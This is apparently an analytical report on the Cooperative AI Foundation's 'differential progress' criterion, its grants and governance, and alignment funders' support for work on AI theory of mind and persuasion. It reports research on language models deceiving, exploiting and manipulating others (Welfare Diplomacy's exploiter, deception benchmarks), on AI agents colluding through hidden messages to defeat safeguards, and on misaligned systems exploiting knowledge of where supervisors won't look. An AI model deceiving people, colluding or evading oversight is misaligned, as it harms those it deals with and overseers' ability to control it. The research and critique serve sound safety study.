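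People who proposed the field also helped govern the Cooperative AI Foundation, which lists Dafoe and his co-author Thore Graepel as trustees and three more co-authors of the paper as advisers. Another trustee, Jesse Clifton, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later became a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation therefore had trustees who understood the field's downsides, including some who had helped list them in the paper. But people with a stake in the field's growth were also deciding how much weight those downsides deserved.

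The Cooperative AI Foundation said it would choose work by neglectedness, importance (whether the research would make advanced AI more cooperative) and tractability (whether progress was feasible). An apparently earlier version of its mission statement lists only these three. The later version adds differential progress, which it defines as significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to progress on dual-use ones. Cooperative capabilities are those that "lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments".

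Its main example of a dual-use skill is the ability to understand other agents, which can improve cooperation but also deception and manipulation. The idea is an asymmetry criterion in the strict sense because it compares the two effects of the research, and it concerns social skill much more directly than NSF's rule does. Under the definition, a project that only made AI better at working out what people believe would not count as progress on cooperation, even if a rescue team would benefit from it. The foundation described the idea as an interest and did not say how much weight it would have relative to importance or tractability.

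### Clifton and Martin's argument

The fullest public statement of the idea came in an online seminar on 10 March 2022, when Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, discussed the foundation's strategy. The abstract, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022), starts from the observation that skills that help an agent succeed among other agents can reduce social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. They argued that if the foundation wanted to benefit all of humanity, it should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and avoid "dangerously dual-use" ones.

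Clifton and Martin acknowledged that nobody could tell whether the foundation was succeeding without a rigorous definition and measure of cooperative intelligence. They presented early-stage work on both but do not seem to have published the result as a paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk had begun work on the concept in 2021 and hoped it would contribute to the foundation's benchmarks. Its selected output for 2022, listed in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), includes a series by Clifton, Martin and a colleague on when technical work can reduce conflict between AI systems, but no paper that defines cooperative intelligence. By then Clifton's group had started developing ways to test how language models behave in situations that call for cooperation.

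The definition is hard to write because "social welfare in a wide range of environments" can mean several things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better theory of mind raises total welfare by 12 points in a rescue team but lowers it by 2 in a sale and by 1 in an election campaign, while a new kind of contract raises it by 2, 3 and 1 in the same settings. The average gain is 3 points for theory of mind and 2 for the contract. A funder who goes by the average would prefer theory of mind, while one who wants a skill that never lowers welfare would prefer the contract. Clifton and Martin's word "robustly" suggests the second reading, but how robust a skill looks also depends on which settings the researchers think to include.

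*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which Clifton co-wrote, gives a more formal account. It builds on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure cooperative intelligence, the researchers vary the other agents as well as the environment, and count the goals that represent mutual gains. They restrict the tests to settings where an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain.

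Rewarding only mutual gains makes a high score easy to interpret, but two agents with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to deceive people, because deception brings no advantage in that setting. Measuring differential progress would require a second set of tests that reward exploitation. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation later invited proposals on how to define such capabilities and whether they are desirable in AI systems.

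### Welfare Diplomacy

In 2023 a group that included Clifton and Lewis Hammond, both then affiliated with the foundation, tried to design a test that reflected the preference. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century. They exchange private messages, then order their armies and fleets to capture places called supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players can gain only at each other's expense, so alliances end in betrayal unless the players settle for a draw. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, the group (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) noted that DARPA had funded research on AI players of the ordinary game, in a project whose stated purpose covered "collaboration, and deception".

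Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game in which skilled play would need cooperation more than betrayal, and explicitly described this as a way to achieve differential progress. They also wanted everyone to be able to gain at once, while leaving the players something to bargain over. They changed three rules:

1. After each winter, players receive points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they keep.
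2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and nobody "wins".

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. Two neighbours each hold five centres and no units in a ten-year game, so each earns 5 points a year and 50 in all. If one builds two units in the fifth winter and keeps them through the sixth, it earns only 3 points in each of those years. In the seventh year it takes two of its neighbour's centres, then disbands the units and earns 7 points a year until the end, for a total of 20 + 6 + 28 = 54. The neighbour, which never rearms, finishes with 30 + 12 = 42. The attacker gains 4 points, but the pair loses 4 because each of the two units took a point a year off the attacker's score for two years.

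#### How the game scores welfare and exploitation

Mukobi and colleagues measured welfare by multiplying the players' average points per year and taking the root that returns the result to the scale of one player's score (the seventh root for seven players). They call this root Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. For the peaceful neighbours it is √(5 × 5) = 5. After the attack it is √(5.4 × 4.2), or about 4.76. Multiplying penalises inequality. If one neighbour averaged 9 points and the other 1, root Nash welfare would be 3, although the plain average would still be 5.

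Their other measure, exploitability, is how much a player or a small coalition can gain by turning on the rest:

exploitability = the largest value, over the coalitions tested, of the smallest gain made by any member of the coalition

The attacker above gained 5.4 − 5 = 0.4 points a year. A coalition's score is the smallest gain among its members, so two attackers working together who gained 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.1. A coalition's plan therefore counts as profitable only if every member gains. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Mukobi and colleagues could not search every possible way of cheating, so they built one type of exploiter and tried it in a few positions. Their figures therefore show that some cheaters gained, but a low figure would not have shown that a model was safe from cheaters.

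They also proved that peace can be stable on a simplified board with at least six players. Everyone takes one neutral centre, then disbands in an agreed year, and the others seize the centres of anybody who breaks the agreement. Disbanding earlier is better for everyone, but it requires players to be able to rearm together and punish a cheat. The arrangement fails if the agreed year is two years before the end, because a cheat then has time to profit and the others have too little time to retaliate. Cooperation in this game therefore depends on the ability to punish, as Dafoe and colleagues had warned.

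#### What the models did

The researchers tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each model played five ten-year games, controlling all seven countries. At each turn it read the rules, the board and the messages, reasoned in private, gave its orders and wrote to the other players. The benchmarks were a program that moved at random and a hand-written program, used as the upper limit, that occupied an agreed set of centres and disarmed after the first year.

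GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, and Claude 2.0 also beat random play. Many of the others only matched random play or did worse, so the paper's summary that most of its agents attained high welfare is generous. The researchers suspected that larger models cooperate better but said they could not establish this, partly because their weaker models had trouble playing at all.

The exploiter played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had no more than ten units in total. It then switched to a military strategy that another program had learned by playing ordinary Diplomacy without messages. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 and collected its points. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models disarmed beside neighbours who were plainly preparing to attack, and Mukobi and colleagues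 called their output "extremely dovish and credulous".

This bears on whether understanding others is dual-use. The exploiter's advantage came from timing and military moves, and needed no special insight into its victims. The victims lost partly because they misread its intentions, so better theory of mind would probably have helped them defend themselves and keep the peace. The researchers had first tried instructing language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well. In 2023, then, language models in this game were poor at both exploitation and defence. That does not hold for later models, since GPT-5 succeeded at planting false beliefs in experiments by Slater and colleagues.

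#### Whether the game favours cooperation

As evidence that the new rules favour cooperation, Mukobi and colleagues reported that players captured centres from one another much less often than in ordinary Diplomacy. They treated the number of captures as a stand-in for skills that undermine cooperation, but it measures the models' propensity to capture, which rises when they are told that conquest wins. The comparison shows that the rules changed behaviour, but it cannot show that training a model on the new game would improve its cooperative skill more than its exploitative skill, because the researchers trained no models on either game.

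An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one model on each version of the game, then testing them all in a negotiation where lying helps. If the copies trained on Welfare Diplomacy negotiated better deals without becoming better liars, that would support the claim. But they might also learn to lie, since a player can gain under the new rules by persuading others to disarm first.

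Mukobi and colleagues listed other limits. They ran few games because most used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Their measures could not distinguish cooperation from collusion, and they were unsure how well lessons from Diplomacy apply to the real world. Their scores are for 2023 models. The later Concordia study addresses the same problem with a wider range of settings and partners. Varying the partners helps with one weakness of the earlier work, since a model that cooperates with copies of itself may not cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

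### Whether the skills are coming anyway

In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post for beginners, a member of the foundation's staff raises the main objection. The staff member recalls thinking that the list of understanding, communication and commitment sounded dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion need the same abilities. The staff member still thinks so, but argues that these abilities are being developed outside cooperative AI anyway, so the field should study them as they emerge and steer their development, promoting beneficial cooperation and suppressing harmful tendencies.

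The first part of the reply is right about understanding. DARPA and the European Innovation Council both funded work on it, and companies improved it without any of this money by building more capable language models. The foundation's $15 million was tiny by comparison. Its backer, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also funded some of the outside development by investing in Anthropic in 2021, partly on the Center on Long-Term Risk's advice.

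But a funder who argues that a theory-of-mind project would do little harm because the skill is coming anyway must also accept that the project would do little good. Proposal A in the first worked example had a 90% chance of happening without the grant, so the grant can be expected to add only 3 of its 30 points of cooperative skill and 2.5 of its 25 points of exploitative skill, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

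The argument also fails for neglected skills. If few companies are building trustworthy mediators or ways for AI agents to make joint commitments, a grant for them changes what exists, and the funder needs a separate reason to think the change is for the better. Dafoe and colleagues offered such reasons for those skills but not for general understanding. A funder who looks for neglected work will therefore make roughly the same choices as one who follows differential progress, supporting institutions and joint commitments over raw skill at reading people.

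Steering is the more promising part of the reply, but it is harder to test. Using benchmarks to steer research carries a risk, even though a test adds no skill by itself. Mukobi and colleagues hoped that their benchmark would spur progress as rapid as earlier benchmarks had brought to other parts of AI. If it did, it would speed up progress in whatever skills the game rewards, so the benchmark's value depends on the untested claim that the game rewards cooperation more than betrayal. Publishing a test of deception carries a similar risk, since a developer could train a model to do well on it. Unlike a test of cooperation, though, it would also help a safety team decide whether to release a model, because the team needs to know how well the model deceives.

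One commenter on the staff member's post said that an AI system may have to train alongside agents that lie to learn to notice liars, and was unsure whether creating such agents was wise. Another worried that AI systems that cooperate well might collude to defeat the safeguards people place on them. The staff member agreed and said that detecting and preventing collusion was among the foundation's grant priorities.

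*Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with people's) would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It advises great care in advancing such skills until researchers are confident that they can align AI. This warning is stronger than the staff member's because it applies even when nobody intends misuse and covers the ability to punish as well as theory of mind.

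The course also says it is not yet clear what differential development should mean in cooperative AI. In practice, it says, researchers often weigh the risks each time they choose a topic or decide whether to publish. Because publication is often irreversible, it recommends caution and advice from colleagues who care about safety. That is a reasonable habit, but outsiders cannot check whether researchers follow it. The foundation's grants are easier to check, because outsiders can compare each award's subject with the foundation's stated preference.

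## The Cooperative AI Foundation's first grants, 2021–2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation has published details of 14 grants that began between 2021 and 2024, worth a total of about $3.5 million. Most of the grants fit its stated interest in advancing cooperative skills faster than dual-use ones. But a charity for cooperative AI would attract such proposals anyway, and in 2024 the foundation found so few suitable proposals that it seldom had to choose between them.

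The Cooperative AI Foundation described the first twelve grants in December 2024 and added the grants to Eugene Vinitsky and Finale Doshi-Velez in a later list (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025). The table groups the grants by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Recipient | Sum | Years | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a lab | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Setting up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) |
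| Support a lab | Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | The first postdoctoral researcher in a lab on multi-agent learning |
| Build a skill | Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Shaping how opponents learn, in larger games |
| Build a skill | Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–2025 | Defining intention, and ways for agents to signal it |
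| Build a skill | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | Modelling how people judge who helps and who hinders |
| Build a skill | Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners |
| Build a skill | Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | Advising negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Measure a skill | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | 2023–2024 | A contest for cooperative agents |
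| Measure a skill | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Testing negotiation and deception in language models |
| Measure a skill | Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Standard measures of cooperation among competing agents |
| Study incentives and institutions | Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | When learning agents start to cooperate unprompted |
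| Study incentives and institutions | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | How one agent's commitments can make others cooperate |
| Study incentives and institutions | Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–2025 | Making an AI system serve a group and not one person |
| Study incentives and institutions | Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How norms for sharing a resource emerge |

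Projects that build a skill received about $1.0 million, and projects that measure one received about $0.9 million. Work on incentives and institutions received slightly less than the measurement projects, and the two labs received about $0.7 million. Some projects fit two groups, and if the Stanford project were counted as measurement, the total for building skills would fall by half.

These sums mostly agree with the audited accounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records Stanford's $500,000 as £392,695, or about $1.27 to the pound. At that rate, the £194,277 recorded for Cornell is $247,364, exactly twice the published grant. Either the published list shows half of the award or the accounts counted it twice.

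### Two labs

The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first two awards before it was ready to take applications, according to its *Announcements*. The foundation's backer also gave Carnegie Mellon $3 million for FOCAL, so the foundation itself was paying for about a seventh of the lab.

FOCAL aims to rebuild game theory for advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on cooperation. Game theory usually models players as separate people who cannot inspect one another's reasoning, but AI agents may be copies of one program. If copies of the same program ran the two factories that share a river, each could reason that the other would make the same choice, so if it dumped waste, both would. Each would then keep its waste out of the river without any contract. The same reasoning could help two copies fix prices against their customers.

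The Oxford lab studies settings in which an agent must account for how others learn, and perhaps influence that learning. In both cases the foundation chose people and a broad subject and let the researchers pick the questions, much as the UK did with its doctoral centre at Glasgow. A preference for some skills over others could have affected the choice of lab, but it had little effect on the lab's later work.

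### Shaping how an opponent learns

Khan's £10,000 grant, the smallest, funded work on opponent shaping, one of the most clearly dual-use skills. An ordinary learning agent treats other agents as a fixed part of its environment, while one that uses opponent shaping takes into account that they learn from its actions and chooses those actions partly to influence what they learn.

In an invented example, two traders deal with each other every week, and each can be fair or cheat. If both are fair, each earns 3 points. If one cheats a fair partner, the cheat earns 5 and the partner earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. One trader is a shaper, and the other learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points.

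| What the shaper does | Shaper's points per week | Learner's points per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies the learner's last move | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cheats every third week, and punishes any cheating by the learner with ten weeks of cheating | 3.67 | 2 | 5.67 |

In both the second and third rows, the learner finds that it gets more points by being fair. In the second, both players do well. In the third, the shaper has taught the learner to put up with being cheated, because 2 points a week is better than the 1 it would get during a punishment. A shaper that cares only about its own points will prefer the third strategy to the second.

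The foundation describes opponent shaping as a way to avoid collectively bad outcomes, which is true of both strategies, since either leads to a better outcome than constant cheating. Khan's project tested existing methods against new kinds of learners and in new environments, and extended them to more complex games. The description includes no performance figures. Methods that work in more games would help whoever uses them, so the work by itself does not favour cooperators. Requiring shapers to be trained on total points rather than their own would have changed that, at least in the funded experiments, and would have been easy to do.

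In related but independent work, researchers rebuilt scenarios from Melting Pot, a set of test environments for groups of learning agents, in a version that needs less computing. This makes it easier for outsiders to find out whether an agent exploits its partners.

### Intentions and honest signals

Halpern proposed to find a useful definition of intention, including the shared intention of a group. One natural test of whether an agent intended a result is whether it would have acted differently had the result not followed. If a warehouse robot leaves a pallet in another robot's path, the obstruction was intended under this test if the first robot would have put the pallet elsewhere with nobody coming, and a side effect if it would have put it in the same place.

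Shared intention is harder. According to the foundation's summary, agents can share an intention only if each has beliefs about what the other intends and will do next. For example, two robots lifting a table must each intend to lift and believe that the other does too, or one will end up lifting alone. Halpern's project therefore depends on theory of mind from the start.

In the second half of the proposal, Halpern planned to explore how agents could signal their intentions and reward or punish one another based on how reliable those signals proved. In a hypothetical example, an agent gains 4 points by promising to give way and then not doing so, and its partner notices half the time. Honesty scores higher only if the penalty is more than 8 points, because the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. Honest agents can lose points too. If the partner wrongly sees a lie in one honest signal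 out of ten, a penalty of 8 takes away an average of 0.8 points per honest signal.

The first half of Halpern's grant, a clear definition of intention, would help investigators recognise tricks but also help agents plan them. The second half, a system of penalties for false signals, would reduce the gains from lying if it worked. It resembles the reputation systems and norms against lying that Dafoe and colleagues had thought might favour cooperation. The grant therefore fits the foundation's preference better than its title, *Integrating Intention Into Cooperative AI*, suggests, but how well it fits depends on whether the second half succeeds. The summary describes aims but no results.

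### Judging who helped and who hindered

Gerstenberg, a psychologist, and Sadigh, a computer scientist, shared $500,000, as much as FOCAL received from the foundation. They planned to show people scenes from simulated worlds in which agents help or hinder each other, ask them what happened, and build models that reproduce their answers. Their main hypothesis was that people consider both the causal role an agent played and what its actions reveal about its intentions.

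The causal part of the model uses counterfactual simulation, replaying the scene with something changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman reaches an exit 90% of the time when a robot pushes a cart out of her way and 40% of the time when the program removes the robot from the scene. The robot raised her chances by 50 percentage points. The model must also judge the robot's purpose. If the robot moved the cart only to reach its charger, people would probably give it less credit. Bayesian theory of mind, as in the food-truck example, can estimate how likely it is that the robot had that motive.

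A problem arises when the robot itself put the cart in the way. Suppose she would have reached the exit 90% of the time if the robot had never existed, 10% if it had left the cart in her path, and 90% after it moved the cart aside. The robot gave her no help compared with a world without it, but it raised her chances by 80 percentage points compared with a world in which it left the cart there. A person who saw only the last few seconds would make the second comparison and might thank the robot.

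A good model of human judgement would also predict that mistake. An auditor could use the model to find out when people misjudge an assistant, and a company could use it to design an assistant that earns gratitude for solving problems it had caused. The model would help cooperators more if developers used it to explain an agent's actions, which is the aim in the project's title, *Action Explanation through Counterfactual Simulation*. Using it as a training signal would be riskier, because an agent rewarded for being judged helpful has reason to learn what *looks* like help. It is unclear from the published summary whether the researchers planned any safeguard against that use.

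### Negotiation and deception in language models

The foundation gave Jaques and Levine $450,000 for the most direct study of exploitation among the four. They proposed a benchmark in which language models converse with people and are scored on negotiation, deception, modelling other agents, and moral reasoning. The foundation reasoned that understanding these abilities better could make it possible to defend against models capable of deception or coercion. It also hoped for better methods of achieving cooperation in conversation.

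With separate scores, a funder could measure differential progress directly. Suppose a model scores 60 for negotiation and 20 for deception, and after a new kind of training it scores 75 and 60. The average would rise from 40 to 67.5 and look like a success, even though deception grew by 40 points and negotiation by 15. Neither the ASIST experiments nor Welfare Diplomacy, the modified board game that rewarded peaceful play, produced such a comparison.

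One remaining difficulty is that the same project was also meant to develop better negotiators, whose developers could train them on the benchmark, including its deception score. Another is that the foundation's summary mentions both capabilities and tendencies, which need separate scores because a model that can deceive but seldom does needs a different response from one that constantly tries and fails.

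Tilli, who ran the grant program, wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (March 2025) that many of the funded projects had not concluded and that it was still early to judge their long-term impact. This was reasonable for projects due to end that year, but it means the foundation chose its next projects without knowing whether the earlier ones had helped cooperators more than exploiters.

### The other skill-building and measurement projects

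Vinitsky's project addresses the credulity that made the language models in Welfare Diplomacy easy to exploit. An agent first learns a variety of strategies, then has only a few rounds to work out how strangers play. To speed this up, the researchers would make it prefer strategies with short descriptions, since "keep to the right" is easier to learn and coordinate on than a rule with thirty exceptions. Vinitsky planned to test in Welfare Diplomacy whether the agents could form stable coalitions with unknown partners and withstand exploitative ones. The test does not measure whether the agents exploit others, though learning local customs quickly could also help them do that.

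Doshi-Velez's project would help people negotiate access and aid in humanitarian crises. A language model would extract the key points from unstructured case files, and a learning system would suggest coalitions that serve several goals over many rounds. Volunteers would try it in invented scenarios, followed by teams of frontline negotiators. How helpful the work is depends largely on who uses it. Helping an aid agency negotiate a convoy's safe passage with an armed group is a good use of the method, but it would also work for the armed group. The summary does not mention any limit on who could have the finished tool.

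The grant to Hadfield-Menell at MIT helped pay for the Melting Pot contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. Its mixed-motive scenarios tested coordination, bargaining and commitment with unfamiliar partners. Accounts describe its aim as cooperative behaviour by agents "while pursuing their own goals". If the score counts only what an entrant's own agents earn, it doesn't fully measure cooperation, because an agent can earn well at its partners' expense. Chakraborty and Wellman's measures avoid this problem by including outcomes for everyone, and would credit an agent's creativity and competence in promoting others' welfare as well as how much it cares about it. However, outcome measures can score a useful lie as highly as useful advice, a problem that also affected DARPA's rescue games.

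The foundation ran a second contest itself in autumn 2024, and the results show how hard the skill is to improve. Competitors built language-model agents for text-based social worlds, and only 15 of 878 submissions beat the best agent the organisers supplied for comparison.

### Incentives and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues had suggested that contracts, mediators and norms might help cooperation much more than coercion. These four projects vary, although that suggestion makes them look like a result of the foundation's preference.

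Barfuss studies public-good games. For example, suppose ten players each have some coins, and every coin put in a common pot triples before the group shares it equally. Each coin put in returns 3 coins to the group but only 0.3 to the giver, so each player gains by keeping it, even though everyone gains if all give. Barfuss wanted to know when learning agents begin to give without being designed to. Such unplanned cooperation is welcome in a climate agreement but not among rival companies' pricing programs. The foundation listed a resulting paper, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, as forthcoming in the journal PNAS.

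Gerstgrasser and Parkes worked on Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and the others respond to it, as drivers do when a city announces a congestion charge. The leader in their project was meant to promote cooperation among the others, but the same mathematics describes a marketplace that announces the highest fee its sellers will bear. Dafoe and colleagues thought this kind of one-party commitment riskier than a contract.

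Procaccia's project is the clearest fit. He set out to align an AI system with a whole group by learning each member's preferences from behaviour and then combining them, either by voting or by Nash welfare, the product of everyone's benefits. Nash welfare avoids having to compare how strongly different people feel. Suppose plan X gives two people 4 points each and plan Y gives them 9 and 1. X has the larger product (16 against 9) and Y the larger sum (10 against 8). If the second person's points are multiplied by ten, as if she used bigger numbers, X still has the larger product (160 against 90) but now also has the larger sum (44 against 19), so the choice by sum changes even though nobody's preferences have. Even in this project, inferring what people want from what they do is a form of machine social intelligence that a manipulator could use.

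Kleiman-Weiner studies how norms arise among self-interested agents that share a limited resource, such as a fishery, and how much communication helps. Norms that prevent overfishing benefit everyone who fishes, but they might also keep newcomers out.

### The 2024 round

The Cooperative AI Foundation opened its call to almost any kind of cooperative AI research, saying it meant to keep the scope "as wide as possible" while the field was young. It took proposals of up to five pages at four deadlines between January and October. Staff screened the proposals, usually two outside researchers reviewed those that passed, and a committee that included the foundation's advisers recommended which to fund.

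The results disappointed the foundation. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), just over 350 applications led to three awards worth £657,000, a success rate below 1%. The payments in the accounts show that these went to Doshi-Velez, to Chakraborty and Wellman, and to Kleiman-Weiner. Two more projects, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revision. The accounts record no payment to New York University, so Vinitsky's was probably one of the two.

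The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in a December 2024 review that it had spent less than half of its grant budget for the year. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of those in scope did not match its priorities. Of the three successful applicants, one had revised their proposal and the other two had to accept conditions based on the reviewers' comments. Several applicants whose ideas had looked promising never resubmitted, although the foundation had encouraged them to.

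The foundation blamed itself for explaining badly what it wanted. The process also took a lot of work, because the foundation had let doubtful proposals through to the next stage and written detailed comments on hopeless ones, which applicants often took as encouragement to try again. Most applicants reported spending 20 to 30 hours on a proposal, so 350 proposals would have taken between 7,000 and 10,500 hours, or roughly four to six years of full-time work, to produce three grants. For 2025 the foundation moved to short first-round proposals, a more specific scope and fewer deadlines.

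### How much could differential progress have mattered?

The foundation had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024. After the three awards, the two projects under revision and the £278,000 spent on PhD fellowships, about £460,000 remained, enough for two more awards of average size. The foundation could therefore fund every proposal that met its standard, so a preference for those that did most for cooperation could not have affected which ones received grants.

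In the worked example of three proposals, a funder choosing one by relative effect and neglectedness picks B. But all three add at least a little more cooperative skill than exploitative skill, so a funder with enough money for all three and no better use for it would also fund A.

The idea could still have led reviewers to reject a proposal outright because it involved a dangerous skill, or to use the conditions to make a project safer. The review does not describe the conditions or mention dual-use skills. It reports that many in-scope proposals did not match the foundation's priorities, and some of those may have been projects that only made AI better at reading people. If so, the foundation chose not to give that reason in a document meant to explain its priorities to applicants.

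The wide call made a strict preference less likely, as did the foundation's general approach that year. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy that at such an early stage it needed to invest in a broad portfolio of activities to learn what works. That is sensible for a new field, but a funder who wants to try many things will accept some that a stricter rule would exclude.

In 2023 the foundation had more room to choose. Its nine recorded awards totalled £1,811,577, above its target for the year, and included Khan's, Halpern's, the Stanford project and the study of negotiation and deception. Its accounts do not include the number of proposals it turned down. The three grants that most directly build skill at understanding or influencing others, Khan's, Halpern's and Stanford's, come to about $640,000, or 18% of the total for all 14 grants. That share is small, as the preference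 for differential progress would predict, but most of it is a single $500,000 award, which tied for the largest the foundation made. The main product of that project is a model of how people judge others' intentions, and a funder that ranked proposals strictly by differential progress would have needed a good argument for supporting it.

The best opportunity to apply the idea in 2024 was probably in the fellowships. The foundation judged about 30% of 150 applications to be relevant and of high quality, which left about 45 candidates for 16 places. Because it had to turn away most of them, a preference for one kind of skill over another could have decided who got in.

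The foundation also supported a few early-career researchers through MATS, an AI safety training program, which it paid £54,544 in 2024. Tilli and Eddington (2025) report in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* that one of these researchers studied how well language models judge their own knowledge and predict what others know. This resembles theory of mind, and the stated purpose was to make information from several models more reliable. Another researcher developed a way to measure how much power an AI agent has, which is closer to measuring harm.

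### Grantees who became advisers

Four of these grant recipients also hold positions at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which lists Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques as advisers and Khan as an affiliate but does not say when they were appointed. Its 2023 accounts describe an informal circle of advisers, some of whom would take on official roles in 2024. Conitzer and Foerster won their grants in 2021, and Jaques and Khan won theirs in 2023, so the awards seem to have come first. FOCAL's and Jaques's grants lasted until 2025, so both were still running when the official roles began.

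Advisers sat on the committee that recommended grants in 2024. The foundation wanted their expertise and thought outsiders would reduce the bias of leaving decisions to a few people. In a field this small, the people best able to judge a proposal on opponent shaping are likely to be its author's collaborators or rivals. The usual remedy is for the conflicted member to step aside. One of the three awards went to the University of Washington, where Jaques works. The accounts and the review do not name the committee's members, so they do not show whether she was on it or took part in that decision.

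The foundation has one policy on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts of interest, but its entry in the official register of charities in England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation*, lists them by title only. The accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions, but that category mainly concerns trustees, senior managers and those close to them, and would not normally cover a grant to an adviser.

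The trustees gained more say over grants between 2023 and 2024. Under the 2023 rules, the two-person executive team could approve any grant below £200,000. By the 2024 accounts the limit was £50,000, so all three awards that year needed approval from the board, which consisted of the five founding trustees. Jesse Clifton, who had argued for differential progress in 2022, joined the board on 6 June 2025 (Charity Commission, *Trustees Cooperative AI Foundation*), so he had no vote as a trustee on any of these 14 grants.

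After the review, staff would make the recommendations for 2025, and advisers would comment on the shortlist and the final choices. The foundation wanted more consistency and accountability, because busy outside advisers had not always been engaged and the committee's membership had changed from round to round. The change also means that grantees no longer help decide on rivals' proposals, but it gives more power to a small staff, whose possible bias the committee was meant to guard against.

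## Alignment philanthropies and theory of mind, 2022–2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with $15 million. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on technical AI safety research. AI safety funders have their own reason to care about social skill in machines, because an AI system whose goals conflicted with its developers' could pursue those goals more easily if it knew what its supervisors believed and where they wouldn't look.

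Alignment funders have paid for tests of whether AI systems can persuade, manipulate and bargain. A few of their grants also aim to make systems better at dealing with others, but none of those found uses the term "theory of mind".

### What the grant lists contain

The evidence comes from searching funders' published grants for theory of mind, user modelling (building a picture of an individual user), persuasion, manipulation and negotiation. Finding no grant this way is weak evidence that none exists, because some descriptions are only two sentences long and the work may be part of a project with a different name. The Hamburg theory-of-mind tests, for example, were part of a European grant for a chatbot with awareness.

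The search did not go through the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund one by one, so it can't establish whether either supported relevant work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts its recommended grants for that year at $34.33 million, but the total doesn't show what the recipients study. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individuals, some of which may have supported relevant work.

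Open Philanthropy made two relevant awards. It recommended $470,731 for research at the University of California, San Diego, led by Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist whose group has also given false-belief tests to language models. It also recommended $596,200 over two years for a Yale project led by the political scientist Josh Kalla, which it describes only as an evaluation of how persuasive language models are.

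Bergen's project comes close to the comparison that ASIST lacked. Language models would talk freely with their counterparts and try to change their minds, encourage them to cooperate or defect in classic games, and negotiate over resources while pursuing a hidden goal. In an invented example, half of players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without talking to a model, 70% cooperate after a model encourages them to, and 20% cooperate after a model encourages them to defect. The model raises cooperation by 20 points and lowers it by 30, so it is more effective at reducing trust than at increasing it.

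Running the same test on later models would let a funder judge differential progress, as long as it accounted for the fact that defection is sometimes the better outcome. For example, customers gain when a member of a price-fixing ring defects. It is unclear from the short public description whether Bergen's team planned to compare the two effects.

The two awards total $1,066,931. For comparison, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists grants of $1,721,079 for a cybersecurity benchmark at the University of Maryland and $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research skills at Princeton (*Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*). Persuasion was therefore a modest part of Open Philanthropy's testing work.

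The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, gives away $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year and does not list the size of each grant. The institute says its funded projects include tests of whether AI agents collude through hidden messages, manipulate one another and exploit their counterparts in negotiations. Another project uses active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce the gap between what they expect and what they observe. Its researchers want agents to be better at cooperating, more inclined to cooperate, and more able to shape their surroundings without disempowering others.

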